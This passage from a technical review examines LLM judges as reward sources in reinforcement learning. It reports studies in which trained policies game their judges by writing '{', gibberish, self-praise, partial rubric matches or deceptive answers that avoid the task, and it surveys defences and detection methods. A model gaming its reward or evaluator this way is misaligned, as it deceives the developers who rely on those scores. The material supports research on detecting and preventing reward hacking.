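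Developers can't solve this problem simply by avoiding hard prompts, because a policy has little left to learn from prompts it already solves. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, since the hard and easy prompts in these runs came from different mixtures of two problem collections.

### How far the prediction reaches

These results come from one small policy, which exploited nothing in 300 steps when no patterns were planted. Even if a judge had accepted every natural occurrence of the patterns, the policy would have received fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step, while the lowest rate that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92. Lyu and colleagues found that the time to the first exploit was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Extending their fitted curve far beyond its data would put the first exploit of a natural pattern after step 10,000.

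The experiments therefore show which planted pattern comes to dominate, but not how soon an ordinary policy would find one by itself. Larger policies may also invent exploits outside the 14 patterns. Policies do find exploits that nobody planted, since the one in the collapsed run began writing "Thought process:" without being taught to.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report another unplanted case in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a rule-based checker and a small judge. The judge saw only the answers that the checker had rejected, so it could only add rewards, whereas Reflection AI's second judge could only remove them.

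Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to check answers made it a more accurate judge of the rejected answers. It recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of its acceptances were right, up from 68 percent.

The more accurate judge gave worse results in training. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply toward the end. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6 percent on six mathematics tests, barely above the 55.0 percent reached with the rule alone. With the original, less accurate judge, the best checkpoint reached 57.3 percent, and the policy did not learn to exploit the judge.

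Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the original judge's weaknesses. A more exact explanation is that the original judge rewarded such exploits less often. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems and the original on 13 percent. When Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both judges on hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

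These experiments don't show that fine-tuning always makes a judge easier to exploit. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question and the original judge's didn't, and Lyu and colleagues kept this difference, so neither experiment can separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt. Seeing the question can make a judge accept many more empty answers, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B in the tests on fixed answers. Huang and colleagues also trained against xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned judge that returns only a verdict, and found no exploitation.

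### How policies exploit rubrics

Rubric judges give partial credit, so a policy can collect undeserved points while writing what looks like a full answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers.

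The analysis covered criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check. A credit counted as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. During training, wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent of the newly credited weight in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science.

In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In other cases, the judge inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but missed the required point. A policy routinely writes answers like these, so it probably triggers these errors often from the first training step. That would explain why the policy could exploit this judge without any planted patterns.

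To study the timing, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in the judge instead of patterns in the policy. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, exploitation began at these steps:

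| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 |
| A strict output format | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Each feature earned the same bonus, so the differences must come mainly from the policy and the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in their settings for the policy to discover. They also found that the policy discovered a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers, though six cases of exploitation are too few to establish this firmly. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so learning to do the task well discouraged self-praise.

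Once the policy had found a feature it could exploit, the share of high-scoring answers with that feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the strict format spread more slowly. When asked directly to use that format, the untrained policy succeeded only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

An LLM-graded benchmark can fail to show the damage. The policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where another LLM compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

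### Small and large judges without a reference answer

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had the judge check solutions without a reference answer. The task was to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, so a program could record the true results. The policy and the judge started as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge stayed fixed during training. The judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, so the policy could not persuade it with commentary elsewhere.

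The policy learned to exploit the judge under three of the four prompts tested. With the fourth, which was the most explicit, the policy improved by about 20 percent, much as it did when the program supplied the rewards. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine whether the same model works as a judge.

Simonds and colleagues report that GPT-4o resisted exploitation and was much less sensitive to its prompt. But the GPT-4o runs they describe used a different policy and a different task (solving integrals), and they stopped these runs early because of the cost. Their report supports trying a stronger judge, but it isn't a controlled comparison of small and large judges.

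### Retraining the judge and blocking patterns

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Retraining the judge on known exploits has produced some of the strongest results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. Across ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. These strings matter only if the policy starts to write them, but retraining has to continue as new exploits appear.

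Blocking a single pattern with a rule helped much less. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern always rejected, and the policy still exploited another pattern in every run. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern it had exploited without the rule. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. For problems with whole-number answers, a broader rule that rejects every answer without a number should work better, because it would block most of the 14 patterns.

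A stronger rubric judge also helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, wrong credits stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and showed no upward trend. But the policy could still exploit the rubric itself. The panel preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims. Adding criteria that penalize errors and irrelevant material might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

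### Checking with another judge and stopping early

Testing a policy on new questions doesn't reveal whether it is exploiting its judge if the same judge grades the answers. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, raised a policy's score on unseen questions from 26.1 to 71.7 percent, but the model that graded those questions had also supplied the training rewards. They acknowledge that this result can't rule out exploitation of that judge. The policy also improved from 25.2 to 33.9 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. This is better evidence of real learning because GPQA is graded with an answer key, not a judge.

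A judge that doesn't supply the rewards can reveal when training has gone wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on GPT-4o-mini's rewards and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. The opposite trends are much stronger evidence of a problem than the size of the gap, because a fixed difference in strictness between the judges could explain the gap but not the trends.

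The second judge doesn't have to grade every answer, which matters because Claude cost 20 times as much per token. It can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi trained a policy against a reasoning judge, and the policy's answers fooled the checking judge too and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Using a trusted scorer for some training steps is also only a partial solution. In the arithmetic experiments, with a trusted scorer every ten steps, policies that would otherwise have stopped improving kept learning, but more slowly. Preventing collapse required a trusted scorer every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger words.

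Stopping early saves compute and seems very effective in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. On science questions, Claude's score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200 and fell to about 46 percent by step 600. Stopping at the peak would have avoided that drop of about 21 points and two-thirds of the training steps. Choosing the best of 30 checkpoints slightly overstates the peak, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large.

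Yang and colleagues propose a defence that randomly removes about 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each step. The judge scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair, but no single criterion is certain to affect the reward. With about half the criteria removed, the science score still dropped by 16.4 points from its peak and ended near 53 percent. That is higher than the ordinary run's score at step 600 but well below that run's peak. The method therefore reduces the damage from stopping late but doesn't remove the need to stop in time.

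A team without a second judge can use the policy's own probabilities to look for a stopping point. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers given the rubric, then measure how much less likely the same answers are without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward did not indicate when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

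An exploit can also show up in training logs. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training and looks for habits that have become more common. It found the exploit in all six runs. Its estimate of when the exploit began was off by at most 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Because every run contained an exploit, the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

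Measuring exposure before training takes little compute compared with a training run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of prompts, about 5 percent of what one training run generates. Testing 14 patterns on 471 problems takes 6,594 judge calls. Repeating the measurement on new checkpoints would help catch patterns that become common only after training begins.

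## Controlled training runs: which judges produce better policies

A judge with higher static accuracy does not always train a better policy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics judge that became more accurate than the original but gave worse results in training. Teams usually compare judges by static accuracy because a test on fixed answers takes far less time than a training run. In 2026 several groups tested the link between accuracy and training results more directly by training the same policy with different judges, or with one judge used in different ways.

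### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general model, with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three public tests of judges. Each judge then supplied the rewards for a separate training run of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction-following and general skills, but the average score on those tests collapsed when the judge was RRM-32B, which is more than twice as large.

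The judges' reasons may explain the difference. In one example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has a bulleted list. A fixed test would count that verdict as correct, but using it in training rewards the policy for adding bullets. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanations with reference explanations. Depending on the test, 37 to 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 20 to 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's.

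This explanation is plausible, but two judges are too few to establish it, and a model's written reasons don't always show what decided its verdict. The mismatch between accuracy and training results is better supported. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which reward models of similar accuracy also produced policies of markedly different quality.

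### A reversal in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The task was to write short stories. Since no program can check a story, they first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair got more votes. It matched the votes on 79 percent of new pairs.

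The reference judge then labeled other pairs of stories, and smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on these labels. Static accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the reference judge on stories written by people. The direct judges learned to output the label, A or B. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right label.

To train the policies, Raychev and colleagues used online direct preference optimization (online DPO) instead of GRPO. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update reduces

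$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the preferred story and away from the other, relative to a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ is a small constant. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the software drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but training with the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings. A lead of $d$ Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, where a win means that the reference judge prefers the policy's story.

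| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

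Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Averaging each run's five best checkpoints instead of using its peak gives the same seven-to-one result. The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one such run, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy kept rising between steps 320 and 460 while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501.

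A separate test compared seven checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The checkpoint with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent. The checkpoints share the same format and training method, so this is cleaner evidence that extra accuracy can make a judge less useful for training, although the test covers only one judge.

Results from Lai and colleagues suggest how that could happen. When they trained Qwen3-14B as a judge and rewarded only correct verdicts, its accuracy on one test rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. The same training barely changed that share for Qwen3-8B, so this side effect isn't inevitable. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study had the same kind of training, with no check on their reasoning.

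The update formula shows another reason accuracy can be a misleading measure of a judge. A wrong verdict reverses the sign of $\Delta$, which changes the update by an amount that depends on the two stories. Two judges with equal error rates can therefore produce different policies if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues give this as a possible explanation but didn't measure it.

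### How far the creative-writing result reaches

The experiment can't show that reasoning itself made the judges worse, because the direct judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement. The reasoning judges' bonus for being right in both orders also had no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a group, and dividing by the group's spread cancelled the doubling.

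A larger concern is that the reference judge belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the other judges and answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct judges that human readers don't have. Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints. It chose the story from the direct judges' policies in 42 pairs, or 52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent. These included 17 of the 40 pairs for policies trained with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 for policies trained with 14-billion-parameter judges. The check is inconclusive, and it used another directly answering Qwen3 model instead of people.

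The winning stories were also repetitive. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect how common an opening is, but a person reading ten stories would notice the repetition. Each setting had only one training run per judge, so the intervals in the table don't cover variation between runs.

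### Reasoning judges that came out ahead

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seemed to show the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges to match its scores on general chat requests, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

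With every direct judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the policy's score from its own judge climbed toward the maximum while its score from the reference judge fell. A larger direct judge only delayed the fall and raised the peak before it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's score kept rising.

Static agreement with the reference judge, corrected for chance and on a scale to 100, didn't predict which judges would succeed:

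| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, direct, with a rubric from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Fell late in training |

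The judge with the highest agreement was among the failures, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge succeeded with almost the lowest.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, however, they found that the policies had learned to get high scores from the reference judge by writing deceptive answers that avoided the task. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected from one policy used the same strategy. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard v2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on that benchmark's creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent.

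The reasoning judges produced better policies only as measured by the reference judge's scores. When a policy exploits a direct judge, its score from the reference judge falls, which reveals the problem. The policies that exploited the reasoning judges also scored highly with the reference judge, so the problem could be detected only by reading their answers.

### Where the two studies agree

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because both found that reasoning judges trained only on verdicts gave poor results. Liu and colleagues got good scores only when the reasoning judge first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Their reasoning judges trained by reinforcement alone failed as the direct judges did. The creative-writing study also trained its reasoning judges by reinforcement alone, and its reference judge wrote no reasoning for them to imitate.

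The studies conflict on direct judges. Raychev and colleagues' direct judges mostly held their gains, while every direct judge in the chat experiments eventually failed. Training length could explain some of this, since the creative-writing ratings stop at about 460 steps and the chat runs lasted up to 1,200. The tasks and training algorithms also differ.

In both studies, the judges that trained the higher-scoring policies worked the same way as the reference judge, which answered directly in one study and reasoned first in the other. This match may explain their advantage, because a policy trained to score well with one judge will tend to score well with a similar one, including through tricks that work on both. Neither study had people rate the trained policies, so the results don't show which format trains more useful ones.

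Longer reasoning did help more. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on short, medium and long reasoning from the reference judge. The versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Under the reference judge, policies did best when trained with the long-reasoning version and worst with the short one.

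A short training run with each candidate judge is better evidence than static accuracy, but a run that is too short can lead to choosing the wrong judge. In the chat experiments, scores under the reasoning judges rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then jumped as the policies learned the exploit, so a 300-step pilot would have missed this.

### Judges larger than the policy

One might expect a judge to need no more capacity than the policy it grades. In the creative-writing study, a larger judge kept helping well beyond that point. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak ratings were:

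| Judge size | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1549 | 1507 |
| 14B | 1719 | 1451 |

Training with a direct judge the same size as the policy produced a rating of 1488. The direct judge with 14 billion parameters raised that by 231 points, which corresponds to winning 79 percent of comparisons. Ratings rose less evenly with size for the reasoning judges, and the one with 8 billion parameters slightly beat the one with 14 billion.

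The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge almost matched the 1736 peak of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge runs only during training, while the policy's size affects the cost of every answer it gives. A large judge can therefore be worth its cost for a model that will have many users, provided that the reference judge's ratings reflect what those users want.

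Judge size seems to matter less when the judge has a good rubric, probably because the rubric already specifies what to look for. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes runs that changed only the judge and kept the rubrics, starting policy and training settings fixed. A 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary Claude Sonnet model. The 235-billion-parameter judge produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed. The Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, so the policy hit its token limit more often.

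The benefit of size is clearest among judges that share a model family and training method, but the largest available judge is not necessarily the safest choice. RRM-32B had more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, yet the policy trained with RRM-32B was the one that collapsed.

### Ratings, verdicts and ties

An accurate reward can still give the policy very little to learn from. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge on 25,600 answers that the policy produced during each training run, using an answer key the judge never saw. When the reward was the judge's probability that an answer was correct, the average error in that probability was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more ordinary way of reading probabilities from the same model. This gain in accuracy only partly carried over to the policy, because in some groups both rewards gave almost no usable signal.

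GRPO needs rewards to differ within a group of answers, and finer scores are one way to create those differences. In a 2026 comparison of judge formats, Zhang and colleagues had judges either mark each rubric criterion true or false or rate it from 0 to 10. In the earlier question about a minor burn, one answer might say only "see a doctor if it gets worse" while another lists the warning signs. With true-or-false scoring, both answers satisfy the criterion about seeing a doctor and get its full 3 points. With ratings of 4 and 9, they get 1.2 and 2.7 points.

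Zhang and colleagues measure ties as the share of answer pairs in a group with identical rewards. In their example, six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal answers form 15 tied pairs out of 28, or 54 percent. Suppose that ratings would have separated most of the six:

| Answer | Reward, true or false | Advantage | Reward, ratings | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
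| 1 | 0.80 | +0.44 | 0.90 | +0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.44 | 0.85 | +0.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | +0.44 | 0.80 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.44 | 0.80 | +0.43 |
| 5 | 0.80 | +0.44 | 0.75 | +0.26 |
| 6 | 0.80 | +0.44 | 0.70 | +0.09 |
| 7 | 0.60 | −0.27 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.40 | 0.00 | −2.34 |

With true-or-false verdicts, the update pushes six answers up equally and teaches the policy mainly to avoid the eighth. With ratings, only one pair of answers remains tied, and the update pushes the best answer up almost nine times as much as the sixth. This is an improvement only if the ratings reflect real differences in quality, since random ratings would just replace ties with noise.

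Zhang and colleagues trained each of two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, once with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the results on four medical and scientific test sets. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of these 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence alone because chance would produce a result at least that good 23 percent of the time. The difference between judges is more informative. Ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B, which may be too small to use an eleven-point scale reliably.

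Switching GPT-OSS-20B from true-or-false verdicts to ratings lowered its measured accuracy in all four training settings, but training with the ratings produced better policies in seven of the eight comparisons. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating that misses by one point still counts as 90 percent right, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting, which fits the idea that ties waste training. But another result from the same experiments suggests that ties matter less than expected. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without explanation on one policy's medical answers, 69 percent of pairs tied, and in 39 percent of groups every answer had the same reward. When it explained its reasoning before the verdict, those figures were 35 and 6 percent. The policies trained with these two kinds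 of verdict still scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321).

### Verdict before critique

Zhang and colleagues compared having a judge give its critique before the verdict, after the verdict, or not at all. Giving the critique after the verdict had the best score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. It did so in all eight comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but in only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B.

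Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge often writes a wrong critique and then follows it. If the judge writes its verdict first, a wrong critique can't affect the verdict. Verdict-first gave the small judge more ties than critique-first, so fewer ties can't explain its advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, verdict-first won three of four comparisons by less than a point each and lost the fourth by 3.5 points, so its advantage may not last at larger sizes.

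The judge service could also save compute by keeping the verdict-first prompt but stopping generation as soon as the verdict appears. A critique that follows the verdict can't change the reward, so the service would return exactly the same rewards while generating only a few tokens per call. The prompt would still have to ask for the critique, because telling the judge to leave the explanation empty gave worse policies in most comparisons. The parser would also have to accept a reply that ends early. Generating full critiques for a small sample of answers would still let the team check the judge's reasons.

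### Turning preferences into ranks

How the software converts verdicts into rewards can matter even when the judge stays the same. Wang and colleagues proposed ranking-based reward construction (RRC) after finding that their generative judge was much better than a discriminative reward model at picking the better of two answers. Yet when they used the judge's probability of preferring an answer as the reward, the resulting policies were only slightly better than those trained with the discriminative model.

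The main version of RRC turns votes into rewards by ranking the answers, settling pairs from the largest margin to the smallest. Suppose there are four answers and eight votes per pair. A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, C beats A by 5 to 3, and all three beat D by 8 to 0. RRC first places D last, then A above B, then B above C. This already puts A above C, so RRC discards the 5-to-3 result that contradicts it. The final order is A, B, C, D, and each answer earns 0.1 for every answer below it, so the rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Counting wins instead would leave A, B and C tied with two each.

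For the version with anchors, a reference policy writes eight of them per prompt in advance, and an answer's reward depends on how many it beats. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a judge of the same size, the results were:

| Reward | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative reward model | 8.2 | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 10.5 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
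| Ranking within the group | 13.2 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Ranking, eight votes per pair | 15.2 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Eight anchors | 10.6 | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes each | 11.8 | 41.3 | 48.6 |

The gain of 5 to 7 points on MATH-500 is more convincing than the result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, because MATH-500 has an answer key, while another LLM grades AlpacaEval 2. But with a 3-billion-parameter judge and no repeated votes, the gain on MATH-500 was less than 2 points.

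More judge calls alone don't explain the improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as RRC, but it scored at most 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for ranking within the group and 35.8 for anchors.

Ranking doesn't capture how much better one answer is than another, a drawback that doesn't show up in the results. A complete ranking of eight answers always produces the same eight rewards, from 0 to 0.7, although Wang and colleagues argue that their rewards reflect the size of the differences. After normalisation, the best answer gets an advantage of +1.43 and the worst −1.43, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. Because ranking doesn't allow ties, the judge has to find differences even among eight nearly identical answers. Anchors avoid this because similar answers can tie by beating the same number of anchors.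 But if the policy improves until every answer beats every anchor, the signal disappears, as Reflection AI saw with its weaker anchors.

### What each choice costs in judge calls

For eight answers to one prompt, and a rubric with ten criteria where there is one, the formats need very different numbers of calls:

| Format | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One overall rating per answer | 8 |
| All ten criteria in one call per answer | 8 |
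| Each criterion in its own call | 80 |
| Every pair once | 28 |
| Every pair, eight votes | 224 |
| Eight anchors | 64 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes each | 512 |

Wang and colleagues say that comparing answers with anchors takes fewer judge calls than ranking them within the group, but with eight answers this is true only for three anchors or fewer. Their runs with eight anchors still took less time than ranking within the group. One likely reason is that the anchors exist before training starts, so the judge can begin as soon as the policy finishes one answer instead of waiting for two.

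Grading all the criteria in one call saves the most computation for the least harm, at least with a capable judge. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a single call produced the better policy in six of 16 comparisons, and separate calls did so in the other ten. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the largest loss from using one call was about 2 points out of 100. The 3-billion-parameter judge did much worse with one call. It became more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list, and in one scientific setting the share of groups in which all eight rewards were identical rose from 3 to 34 percent.

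A service with enough GPUs can process 80 short calls at once, but a judge has to write the tokens of a single verdict one after another. At 50 tokens per second, the 982 tokens of reasoning from the best judge that Liu and colleagues trained take about 20 seconds, and running more copies of the judge doesn't shorten that. They reserved 32 GPUs for the reasoning judges, as many as for training the policy. Comparing pairs of answers made training take about six times as long again, so they gave up larger pairwise experiments.

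Extra votes are the easiest judge calls to cut. Going from one vote to eight takes eight times as many calls, and it raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.3 points for ranking within the group and 1.9 for anchor comparisons. Switching from the judge's probability to a single round of anchor comparisons also takes eight times as many calls (64 instead of 8), but it added 3.6 points.
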